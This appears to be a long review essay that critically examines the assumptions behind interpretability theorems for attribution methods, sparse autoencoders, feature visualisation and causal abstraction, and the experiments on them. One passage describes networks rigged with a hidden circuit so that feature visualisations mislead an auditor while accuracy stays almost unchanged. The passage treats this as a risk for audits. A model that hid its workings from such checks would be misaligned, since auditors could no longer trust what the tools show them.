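These theorems are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 papers from 2025 that use the term, compared with two from 2022. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis without testing it in order to justify a method.

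A strong version of the hypothesis says that all features are linear directions, and researchers have found counterexamples. For instance, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle. A weak version says that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues argue that this version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features.

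The circle also shows how SAE theorems can fail to apply even if the weak version is true. Suppose a dictionary represents the days with seven evenly spaced directions in a plane. Each day then has a sparse code with one active feature. But days three apart point in nearly opposite directions, so the coherence is at least 0.90, and any three of the seven directions are linearly dependent. Because the coherence and spark conditions apply to the whole dictionary, both then cover only inputs with one active feature. The condition of Nelson and colleagues can still hold, because two inputs that each mention one day involve at most two of these directions.

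Lee and colleagues propose stating the hypothesis for one model, one layer, one feature and one distribution of inputs. Let $\mathrm{emb}(x)$ be the activation for input $x$ and $y(x)$ the feature's correct value. The feature is linearly represented if some linear map predicts it with an average loss within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ chosen by the researcher:

$$\exists\,W,b:\quad\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[\ell\bigl(W\,\mathrm{emb}(x)+b,\;y(x)\bigr)\bigr]\le\varepsilon.$$

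To test the separate claim that the model uses the feature, researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes as expected.

In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear maps correctly identified whether a square held a black or a white piece only 62% to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the task was to identify whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Under the definition of Lee and colleagues, these are two hypotheses. With a tolerance of 5% errors, the linear maps for colour fail and the one for ownership passes. Without the definition, one could describe the same results as either a success or a failure for the hypothesis.

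As with the product terms added to LIME's linear model, a good fit means little unless the test uses far more inputs than the activations have dimensions. (An unrestricted nonlinear map would make even a large sample uninformative.)

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that a claim should specify which changes to the activations count as mere changes of description. For example, a transformer's attention layers compute products between vectors called queries and keys. If we multiply one coordinate of every key by 3 and divide the same coordinate of every query by 3, the products and the model's behavior stay the same. But the key directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which were perpendicular, become $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, with a cosine of 0.8. The coherence and isometry of a dictionary for keys therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates,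 but its spark does not, because rescaling preserves linear independence. This rescaling does not change the main stream of activations between layers, so the objection does not apply to angles measured there.

Yao and colleagues also note that directions can be nearly perpendicular just because there are many dimensions, so low coherence is weak evidence that a model has learned separate concepts. They ask researchers to show that any reported geometry is stable across seeds before attributing it to more than a single training run.

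These proposals make claims about individual features testable, but the recovery theorems make the stronger assumption that the whole activation is a sparse sum, including the parts that no one has named. Even many successful tests of features such as piece ownership would not establish this, because each test shows only whether a linear map can read one property from the activation, not what else the activation contains. To make the stronger assumption falsifiable too, a researcher would have to fix the number of directions, the number of active features and the permitted error before training the SAE. Otherwise, someone defending the assumption can respond to any reconstruction failure by adding more directions.

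## Do theorems about the limits of explanation rest on safer assumptions?

Some theorems show that an explanation cannot answer a certain question about a model. The assumptions of these theorems are often easier to satisfy than those of a guarantee, but the theorems imply less about any particular network.

A guarantee covers every model in some class, such as all additive models, so anyone who relies on it has to show that their own network belongs to the class. An impossibility theorem usually proves that the class contains two models with the same explanation but different behaviour. One such pair is enough, and we can often find it by studying the architecture without looking at any trained weights. The impossibility also holds for any larger class but, unlike a guarantee, may not hold for a smaller one. Trained networks are a small part of what an architecture can represent, and they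 may not include such a pair.

### The same score for opposite effects

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction over a baseline, which is a set of comparison inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature curves, each feature gets the score it would get if its curve were the whole model. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one.

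For an additive model, these two properties force each score to be the height of the feature's curve above its average, as in the recovery theorem for SHAP. The average depends on the whole curve, so two curves can have the same height and the same average but opposite slopes at the input. Suppose customers' incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100,000 dollars, and two models predict repayment from income alone, with straight lines between these points:

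| Income (dollars) | 0 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Both models have an average prediction of 0.4, so both give an applicant who earns 50,000 dollars a score of +0.2 for income. A raise of 10,000 dollars would increase the prediction to 0.7 under model A and reduce it to 0.5 under model B.

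Suppose a rule uses only the scores to decide whether a raise would help. It must treat the two models alike. If it answers "yes" with probability $\tau$, it is right with probability $\tau$ for model A and $1-\tau$ for model B. Bilodeau and colleagues define specificity as the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models with one behaviour, and sensitivity as the lowest among all models with the other. They prove that

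$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1,$$

which is no better than tossing a coin.

The proof requires a "moderately rich" model class, which must include every model that has the given behaviour near the input and consists of at most two linear pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can represent all such models if the behaviour is piecewise linear. The feature must also vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of the input. A bank can check all of this from the architecture and the data.

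Checking more about the network does not necessarily help. Models A and B are both additive, so a bank whose model passed the additivity test perfectly still wouldn't know which one it had. Both are also fairly smooth, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds when the class contains only models with a limited Lipschitz constant. But the theorem is about conclusions drawn from the scores alone. The bank can tell which model it has by querying it at 55,000 dollars, where model A outputs 0.65 and model B outputs 0.55, but an applicant who sees only the scores can't do this.

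### Are trained networks like the worst case?

A bad pair may be too unusual to occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also average over simple models of the form $ax^n-x$ at the input $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the baseline average of $X^n$ is between ½ and 1, a complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the slope for more than a quarter of these models.

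That condition is not sufficient. The score is $a(1-\mathbb{E}[X^n])-(1-\mathbb{E}[X])$ and the slope is $an-1$. For $n=2$ and a baseline split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the score and slope have different signs for 31% of the models. For a baseline spread evenly from 0.8 to 1, they have different signs for only about 1%. The negative result does hold if the baseline has mean zero, so in this case it is missing an assumption.

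Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image collections. For each dataset they trained ten networks and took 20 test inputs. They shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. They checked whether the feature's score predicted recourse, meaning whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. They also checked whether the score predicted if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, which matters for finding spurious features such as a watermark on an X-ray.

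SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

The recourse result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the tested rule would also fail on a linear model. Under this rule, a high score means that raising the feature will increase the output. A linear model with weight $w$ gives a SHAP score of $w(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$, which has the wrong sign whenever the feature is below its average. If the feature is distributed symmetrically, the rule is wrong half the time, even though dividing the score by $x-\mathbb{E}[X]$ would recover the slope exactly. This sign error could also explain why Integrated Gradients tended to do better when the baseline was each feature's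 minimum instead of its average, since $x$ is then never below the baseline.

The experiment shows that a common way of reading SHAP scores is unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite research that used attributions this way to decide which features to adjust for fairness. But the theorem covers every rule based on the scores, including the corrected one, and the experiment doesn't show that trained networks resemble the theorem's worst case.

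The sensitivity results are better evidence, because larger weights in a linear model produce larger scores on average. For images, though, the SHAP software hid groups of pixels together, so each pixel's score partly reflected its neighbours.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and querying the model until the answer is clear. Suppose a model has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and we want to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. If some increase does so, the output must also differ from the original at every increase less than 0.01 away from that one. Three queries, raising the feature by 0.009, 0.027 and 0.045, therefore settle the question.

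The cost grows quickly when several features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random queries would detect such a change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. (Their formula overstates the chance of finding a change that peaks at the edge of the range. A grid with three values per feature avoids this problem and takes 59,049 queries.)

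This guarantee applies only if its assumption holds for the network being queried. The number of queries depends on an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. With the bound of 727 from the network discussed earlier, the single-feature question would take about 1,800 queries instead of three. With the largest value found by sampling, 19.28, it would take about 50, but the answer would no longer be certain.

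### Pictures of what a unit detects

Feature visualisation starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until it activates one unit of a network as strongly as possible. Researchers use the resulting picture to infer what the unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked how much such a picture can reveal about the unit's response to other images.

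Geirhos and colleagues assume that the user knows the highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them. The user can always guess the midpoint, which is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that no other method has a better worst-case guarantee for neural networks in general, for networks trained to minimise their error on data, or even for monotone functions. Knowing the extremes doesn't always determine a linear function either. With inputs between 0 and 1, $0.9x_1+0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1+0.9x_2$ both have a minimum of 0 at $(0,0)$ and a maximum of 1 at $(1,1)$, but at $(1,0)$ the first outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1.

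Geirhos and colleagues also built bad cases from real networks. They gave the image classifier Inception-V1 a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualisation. A unit that responds to feathers works as usual on photographs, but for visualisations the circuit passes on a different unit's activation, so the picture shows a donut. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another classifier, ResNet-50, they added units that stay inactive on photographs. This made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

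How much these constructions matter depends on who supplied the network. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, but a company that wants to hide something from an auditor can build one deliberately, so the auditor can't dismiss the possibility as rare.

For ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues propose a sanity check. A good visualisation of the "cat" unit should activate the earlier layers in roughly the same way as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity in the unmodified Inception-V1, on a scale where photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations' scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

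Unlike the theorem, this is evidence about a network that people use. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images, but the check doesn't directly test whether a picture shows the right features. A pencil drawing of a cat might also activate the early layers differently from a photograph, yet still show ears and whiskers. Running the check on drawings would help separate misleading content from unusual style. Geirhos and colleagues do not treat passing the check as a guarantee, and they recommend using visualisations to explore ideas but not to confirm them.

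### What the reader already knows

An informative explanation narrows down what the model might be doing on other inputs. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) measures this with Rademacher complexity. To compute it, we draw random inputs, label each one +1 or −1 by coin toss, and see how well the best function in a class matches the labels, on average over many draws. An explanation is informative if the functions consistent with both the prediction and the explanation match random labels less well than those consistent with the prediction alone.

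By this definition, the gradient at an input is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. We can bend the function that best matches the random labels in a tiny region around the input until it has the required gradient. The random inputs almost never fall in that region, so the match is just as good. The gradient becomes informative if there are limits on both its size and how fast it changes.

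This result shows a gap in a positive claim by Bilodeau and colleagues. They state that there is always some distance within which we can use the gradient to tell whether a model is sensitive to a feature. This is true of any single differentiable model, but they state it for a whole class of models at once. Whatever distance we choose, some differentiable model is flat at the input and changes sharply within that distance, so the claim also needs a limit on curvature.

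Other kinds of explanation follow a similar pattern. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 50,000 dollars", together with the share of cases under the rule that get the same decision. If that share is 100%, the anchor is informative even if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but at 99% it is not. A counterfactual explanation names a similar applicant who got a different decision. If it names the closest such applicant, it is informative for very large classes of models, because everyone closer must get the original decision. Practical algorithms rarely guarantee that they find the closest one.

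Günther and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that we can't deduce any "tangible information" from an uninformative explanation. Someone who learns that the model approves 99% of applicants above 50,000 dollars knows that the next such applicant will probably be approved. Their definition of "uninformative" doesn't count this as information because it allows the function to be chosen after the random applicants are known, so all of them can belong to the 1% that the model rejects. But a bank's model is already fixed when the next applicant arrives.

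Under this definition, a guarantee depends on what the reader knows as well as on the model, because the class contains every model the reader still considers possible. If a bank shows that its model is a tree with at most three levels of splits, its SHAP scores become informative, although neither the model nor the scores have changed. They may be only slightly informative, since the definition counts any reduction in complexity, however small. Günther and colleagues leave open how simple a class has to be for explanations to be useful in practice.

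### Any algorithm in any network

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Suppose a sentence says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the network has to predict "Juana". An algorithm could first record whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Researchers look for the part of the network's activations that holds this record, copy it from the run on one sentence into the run on another, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm predicts. The share of cases in which it does is called interchange intervention accuracy.

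The record need not sit in particular neurons, because a reversible alignment map first rewrites the layer's activations in new coordinates. Researchers usually allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm that solves the task passes the test perfectly, for any network that meets five assumptions.

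| Assumption | What it contributes to the proof | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one | A single real number can label each input | Text and digital images, but not arbitrary real vectors |
| Different inputs have different activations in every layer | The map can tell which input it is dealing with | Proved only for some networks, with exact real numbers |
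| Each layer has activations that lead to every possible answer | The map can always steer the network to the required answer | Can fail if the output layer is too restrictive, but rarely seems to |
| The algorithm's variables fit into the layers in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer | Each variable has a place | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
| The network solves the task | The answer is right when nothing is swapped | Researchers can test it on samples |

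The proof gives every input its own number in each new coordinate, so any one coordinate identifies the whole input. When researchers copy a coordinate from another run, the resulting mix of coordinates identifies the inputs involved. The map then sends that mix to an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer. The map works like an enormous lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as "extreme overfitting".

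This theorem is a negative result, but logically it guarantees that a map exists for every network that meets its assumptions. It therefore applies to a particular network only if the assumptions hold for that network. Sutter and colleagues prove the second assumption for transformers only at initialisation, before any training.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to trained transformers. For any two different prompts, the weights that give both the same final activation form a set of zero volume. Random initial weights fall outside that set with probability 1, and a step of gradient descent can't map a region of positive volume into it. The proof requires smooth activation functions such as GELU, so it excludes ReLU. It covers ordinary gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with a variant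 called Adam. In billions of comparisons on six language models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same final activation.

Real computers round numbers, which can break the theorem. The small version of GPT-2 accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, or about $2^{15{,}992}$ prompts. Its activation at the last token has 768 numbers. With 16 bits each, they have only $2^{12{,}288}$ possible values, so some prompts must share an activation, even if billions of tests never find them. This does less damage to the assumption of Sutter and colleagues, which concerns the activations at all tokens together. Their proof has a more serious problem, because a 16-bit coordinate has at most 65,536 values and can't label more inputs than that. (A map could spread each label over several coordinates, but that would need a different proof.)

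In experiments, flexible maps can succeed even when the assumptions fail. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps and tested Pythia models of several sizes on the names task. The maps reached almost perfect accuracy on randomly initialised models, which can't do the task and so violate the last assumption. In a small network for comparing vectors, the maps exceeded 80% accuracy before the network had any training. However, accuracy for one algorithm for that task stayed at about 50% with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

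A high score with a flexible map is therefore almost no evidence that a particular network uses the algorithm. A randomly initialised copy of the network can serve as a control, because if a method finds the algorithm there, it must come from the method itself. Linear maps did better on this test. In the largest Pythia model, their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, although it sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy. Testing on new cases also helps show whether a map is acting as a lookup table. The flexible map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences.

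## What can be kept when an assumption fails?

When a network violates a theorem's assumption, a user who still needs an explanation can look for a proof that doesn't need the assumption, work out how much error a violation of a given size can cause, or change the network so that the assumption holds. They can also check the theorem's conclusion directly.

### Dropping the assumption

Canizales and colleagues assumed monotonicity for both of their kinds of explanation, but they also proved that minimal contrastive explanations never needed it.

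A set of concepts is contrastive if erasing some or all of them, while keeping every other concept, changes the prediction. Testing every combination for a set of ten concepts would take 1,023 runs. A shortcut is to erase all ten at once and run the head once, but this can miss contrastive sets. For example, erasing "water" from a photograph of a ship might change the prediction, while erasing "water" and "harbour" together changes it back. The shortcut would wrongly reject the pair, but it would not miss a minimal set, because "water" is enough by itself.

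The proof generalises this example. In a minimal contrastive set, some combination of erasures changes the prediction. If that combination left out any concept in the set, the erased concepts would form a smaller contrastive set, which contradicts minimality. The combination must therefore erase the whole set, which is what the shortcut tests. Conversely, suppose the shortcut accepts a set and rejects all its smaller subsets. None of those subsets can be contrastive, because if erasing some combination of a subset's concepts changed the prediction, the shortcut would accept that combination.

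This argument does not cover sufficient explanations, which must preserve the prediction for every combination of the other concepts. A minimal explanation can fail this requirement because minimality concerns only its subsets, while the failures occur when concepts outside it are added back. Suppose a model predicts "ship" from "harbour" alone, "truck" from no concepts, and "deer" from "harbour" and "forest" together. Then "harbour" passes the one-run check and is as small as possible, but it is not sufficient.

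Contrastive explanations can still help to test sufficient ones, even if the head is not monotone. A set of concepts is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one concept with every minimal contrastive explanation. If it shares no concept with one of these explanations, erasing that explanation changes the prediction while the whole set stays in place. One such explanation is therefore enough to show that a set is not sufficient, without further runs. Confirming that a set is sufficient requires the complete list of minimal contrastive explanations, which is much harder to get. For cars that ResNet18 recognised correctly, one of the searches by Canizales and colleagues found about 1,600 contrastive explanations per image, with no guarantee that it had found them all.

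Canizales and colleagues conclude that violations of monotonicity do not affect the correctness of their algorithms for contrastive explanations. This is true of the one-run check, but two of their three algorithms can report a set as minimal when a smaller one would do. These two drop one concept at a time from a set and stop when erasing the remaining concepts would no longer change the prediction, whichever concept they drop. Suppose erasing "water" alone changes the prediction, erasing any two of "water", "harbour" and "boat" does not, and erasing all three does. Starting from all three, the algorithm cannot drop any concept, so it reports the full set as minimal even though "water" alone is enough. The third algorithm avoids this by trying small sets first, but Canizales and colleagues limited it to two concepts.

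### Bounding the damage

Most assumptions cannot simply be dropped. In *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, Rambachan and Roth (2023) ask how large a violation of the parallel-trends assumption would have to be to overturn a result. This is the assumption in the example of the two towns and the training course.

They limit the possible violation in one of two ways. The first limit is relative. In each year after the policy, the trends may diverge by at most $\bar M$ times the largest one-year divergence seen before it. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.50 dollars, and the pay gap between the towns never changed by more than 0.10 in any earlier year. With $\bar M=1$, the true effect is between 0.40 and 0.60, apart from sampling error. The effect could be zero only if $\bar M$ were at least 5, and this threshold is called the breakdown value. If sampling error alone allows effects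 as low as 0.30, the breakdown value is about 3. Their intervals also allow for error in measuring the earlier changes. Divergence can accumulate, so an effect of 0.50 measured two years after the policy would have half the breakdown value.

The second limit is on how much a trend's slope can change. If the gap had been growing by 0.10 every year, the economist would subtract that trend, leaving an effect of 0.40, and then ask how far the trend could have departed from a straight line. A slope change of 0.40 in the first year would remove the effect.

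Economists have to argue about which values of $\bar M$ are plausible, but someone studying a network can measure the violations and compare them with the breakdown value. (Applying the idea to networks in the following way is an original adaptation, not a published method.)

Suppose we restore concepts in random order, and at each step the chance that the new concept undoes the prediction is at most $p$. The chance that this happens at least once in $m$ steps is at most $mp$, whether or not the failures are independent. The prediction therefore holds throughout with probability at least

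$$1-mp.$$

With $p=0.02$, ten restorations preserve the prediction with probability at least 0.8. If all 290 concepts outside a ten-concept explanation are restored, the bound is above zero only when $p$ is below 1/290, or about 0.0034. No better bound is possible from $p$ alone, because a single concept might always undo the prediction. That concept would account for only one step in 290, but every complete sequence would include it.

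To guarantee 80% over all 290 steps, $p$ must be below 0.00069. Supporting that bound with 95% confidence takes about 4,350 independent checks without a failure by the $3/n$ rule, compared with 150 for ten steps. The checks should come from random points along the whole sequence, because the failure rate may change as concepts return.

The most stable behaviour that Canizales and colleagues tested kept its prediction in 99.1% of checks. If every restored concept had the same chance of permanently undoing the prediction, that chance would be about 0.16%. The model had a vocabulary of 200 concepts, so the lower bound on the prediction's chance of surviving the restoration of the other 190 would be about 69%. For the river images, the same reasoning gives about a 12% chance of undoing the prediction per concept, so the bound gives no guarantee beyond eight restorations.

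The bound can also be far too pessimistic. With $p=0.02$ and 290 steps, independent failures would leave only 0.3% of sequences intact. But if the failures were concentrated in a few sequences, as many as 96% could be intact. The share can't be higher because a sequence can fail at most at every second step; the prediction has to return before a concept can undo it again. Running complete sequences and counting those without a failure is therefore more informative.

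Either way, the conclusion is weaker than the promise of a sufficient explanation, because these probabilities apply only to concepts restored at random.

The stronger guarantee can still hold if the size of violations is limited. If restoring one feature never lowers the score by more than 0.01, a set that scores 0.9 stays at or above a threshold of 0.5 after any 40 restorations. However, the 0.01 limit must hold at every mask, which sampling cannot establish. Some theorems explicitly allow limited violations, for example through the approximate isometry condition for sparse autoencoders.

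### Enforcing the assumption

Multiplicative smoothing solves this problem by building a new classifier whose output can change only by a known maximum amount. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, call an explanation stable if adding more features to it never changes the prediction. This differs from the kind of stability in which similar inputs get similar explanations. In one of their examples, a Vision Transformer recognises a goldfish from the top quarter of an image's patches, as ranked by SHAP, but predicts an axolotl when one more patch is added.

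The method wraps an existing classifier $h$ in four steps:

1. Choose a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, such as 1/8.
2. Draw random masks that keep each feature with probability $\lambda$ and set the rest to zero.
3. Run $h$ on the input under each mask.
4. Average the resulting class probabilities. The average is the output of the smoothed classifier $f$.

This limits the effect of a feature because a patch can change the output of $h$ only under masks that keep it. If a mask hides the patch, the masked input is the same whether or not the patch was already hidden, so $h$ gives the same output. A random mask keeps the patch with probability $\lambda$, and a class probability can change by at most 1 under each such mask, so the average changes by at most $\lambda$. Adding $r$ patches changes it by at most $\lambda r$.

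Adding patches can therefore lower the leading class by $\lambda r$ and raise the runner-up by the same amount. If their probabilities are $p_A$ and $p_B$ when $f$ sees only the explanation, no addition of fewer than

$$r=\frac{p_A-p_B}{2\lambda}$$

patches can change the prediction. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 and $\lambda=1/8$, this gives 3.4, so the explanation is stable under any addition of up to three patches. The gap cannot exceed 1, so $\lambda$ has to be at most 1/2 to cover even one patch.

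The proof does not require the features to be hidden independently, which makes it possible to reduce the computation. With independent masks, an exact average over all masks of 64 patches would need $2^{64}$ runs. Xue and colleagues instead give each patch a fixed position on a circle, rotate all the positions by one random amount, and keep the patches that land in a fixed arc covering a share $\lambda$ of the circle. With 64 possible rotations, 64 runs give the exact average, so there is no sampling error to weaken the guarantee.

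Multiplying a mask by a random mask can only hide more features, because the zeros for hidden features stay zero. Ordinary smoothing adds random noise instead, which doesn't work here because it can change a hidden feature's zero to another number and so put part of that feature back into the input.

Xue and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into 64 patches. At $\lambda=1/8$, the guarantee covers only four of them, even for a perfectly confident classifier. If an explanation has 16 patches, covering the other 48 would require $\lambda=1/96$. The classifier would then receive, on average, a sixth of a patch from the explanation, so its input would usually be blank. Xue and colleagues also prove a matching guarantee for removing patches from the complete image. If both guarantees hold for the same class, each has to cover only 24 patches, but that still requires $\lambda=1/48$.

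Explanations may be much more stable than these guarantees show. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that changed the prediction, explanations often withstood additions of up to half the image, although a search cannot prove stability.

Smoothing also reduces accuracy, because $h$ has to classify images with most of their content missing. Xue and colleagues trained their models further on masked inputs to reduce this loss, but accuracy still fell as $\lambda$ decreased. It fell more for ResNet50 than for the Vision Transformer and RoBERTa, a language model.

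The proof also shows that the property making the explanation stable prevents the model from relying heavily on any one feature, even when it should. At $\lambda=1/8$, no single patch can change the probability of a class by more than 12.5 percentage points. If the only sign of a disease on an X-ray fits into one patch, the smoothed model cannot give that patch enough weight.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier $f$, not the original classifier $h$. A hospital that keeps using $h$ but shows explanations of $f$ has no guarantee for the predictions its doctors see.

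### Sampling instead of smoothing

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objections to the earlier method and proposes a guarantee for the original classifier. The guarantee is based on the stability rate. Of all the ways to add up to $r$ features to an explanation, this is the share that leave the prediction unchanged. An explanation is stable in the earlier, strict sense if its rate is 100%.

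Their algorithm draws additions at random and counts how many preserve the prediction. To estimate the rate to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. An error of ten percentage points at 90% confidence takes 150 runs, and an error of five points at 95% takes 738. The number does not depend on the size of the model or the number of features. In one example, explanations from LIME and SHAP looked almost the same but had clearly different stability rates, which the user would not have known from looking at them.

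Jin and colleagues also describe a way to certify strict stability by sampling, but it amounts to the $3/n$ rule. If none of 299 sampled additions changes the prediction, one can be 95% confident only that at most 1% of all additions would, and those may include the one patch that changes the prediction from goldfish to axolotl. Jin and colleagues say that their certificates are stronger than those from smoothing. Their certificates cover larger additions and leave the model unchanged, but they allow some of the covered additions to change the prediction, which smoothing certificates do not.

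The sizes of the sampled additions also matter. Suppose an explanation leaves out 48 patches and $r=10$. About 75% of the possible additions have exactly ten patches, and only 48 out of nearly nine billion have one. Every single-patch addition could change the prediction without noticeably affecting the estimated rate. Those 48 are easy to check directly, and checking every addition of up to three patches takes about 18,500 runs. For a small $r$, checking every addition can establish strict stability for the original classifier without smoothing it, given enough computing time.

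Jin and colleagues still find mild smoothing useful, because it hides only a small share of the features and reduces accuracy only slightly. They prove that if the original classifier's stability rate is at least $1-Q/\gamma$, the smoothed classifier's rate is at least $1-\lambda Q/\gamma$. Here $\lambda$ is the probability of keeping each feature, $\gamma$ is the score's distance from the decision boundary, and $Q$ depends on how the score responds to combinations of features. If the original lower bound is 60%, smoothing with $\lambda = 0.75$ raises it to 70%.

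The formula uses the same $\gamma$ for both classifiers, although smoothing can also bring the score closer to the boundary. Suppose the score is a sum of separate contributions from the visible features, and the prediction depends on whether the sum is positive. Smoothing multiplies every such sum, and so its distance from zero, by $\lambda$. No prediction changes, and the stability rate stays the same. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that smoothing will make a particular explanation more stable, though Jin and colleagues report that smoothed classifiers tended to be more stable in their experiments.

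### Verifying the conclusion directly

A tester can also skip the general theorem and prove its conclusion for one network and one neighbourhood of an input. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) does this for heat maps that show which parts of an image contributed to a prediction. It computes the lowest and highest values each heat-map pixel can take when no image pixel changes by more than a set amount. If the lowest value of each of the top 15 heat-map pixels is above the highest value of every other pixel, no image change within that limit can alter which pixels are in the top 15.

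For a small network that recognises traffic signs, the method certified the map of a "no entry" sign against changes of up to 0.0009. An attack with changes of 0.002 displaced one of the 15 pixels, and an attack with changes of 0.07 displaced all but three. The true limit lies between the certified limit and the smallest change with which a known attack succeeded, which was on average four to five times larger.

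In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply the approach to language models. They ask whether the most active features of a sparse autoencoder stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. They also test transcoders, which use sparse features to approximate the output of one block of the model instead of reconstructing activations.

They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked one word with several meanings from each, and rephrased the text before it. A minor change replaced one word with a synonym, a medium change replaced every content word, and a major change had a language model rewrite the sentence. They recorded the activations at the chosen word for all the versions and drew a box around them, using the lowest and highest value in each dimension. An attack then searched the box for the point where the top 20 features differed most from those of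 the original sentence.

The table gives the overlap between the two top-20 lists, averaged over layers. The overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so 0.54 means the lists share 14 features.

| Model | Feature network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
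| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Gemma 2's SAE kept about 14 of its top 20 features even under major changes, while the overlap for GPT-2's SAE fell to 0.05 in the worst layer. Ladner and Althoff's conclusion that almost all the dominant features change is therefore true of GPT-2's SAE but not of Gemma 2's.

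More importantly, these overlaps compare a sentence with a point the attack chose, which may be one that no sentence produces, rather than with a paraphrase. The attack can choose any point in a box around the activations of the sentence and its paraphrases. Even with only one paraphrase, this box can have $2^{768}$ corners in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The paper's opening example has the same problem. It presents a synonym as changing the features for "culture" from biological to unrelated ones, but the attack found the unrelated features at another point in the set built from the paraphrases. Computing the overlap at the paraphrases would show how often rewording changes the interpretation.

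Ladner and Althoff point out that an SAE that always activated the same features would have a perfect overlap but explain nothing. They therefore also certify a bound on how far an SAE's reconstruction can be from the model's activation, in the worst dimension, anywhere in the box. Their verifier sends the whole box through the SAE at once. It computes linear steps directly and encloses each nonlinear step between two straight lines, so the result is sure to contain every possible error but may be larger than necessary.

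Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the size of this set of possible errors. The certified bound became about 90% tighter but was still very loose. Its median was about 50, roughly 70 times the 0.69 that the median box extended from its centre in any dimension. Closer to the original sentence, retraining made the bound looser. In a separate test with boxes extending only 0.01, the median bound rose from 11 to 30. This suggests that the retrained SAE reconstructs unchanged activations less accurately, a loss that Ladner and Althoff describe as slight.

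They also calculated how many of the top 20 features are certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. Before the activation function, each feature's strength is a linear function of the model's activation, so its exact range over the box is easy to compute. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Even after retraining, only two or three features met this condition. The true number may be higher, because the other features cannot all reach their highest values at the same point. The retrained SAE also had only 14 active features on average, so its top 20 must often have included inactive ones.

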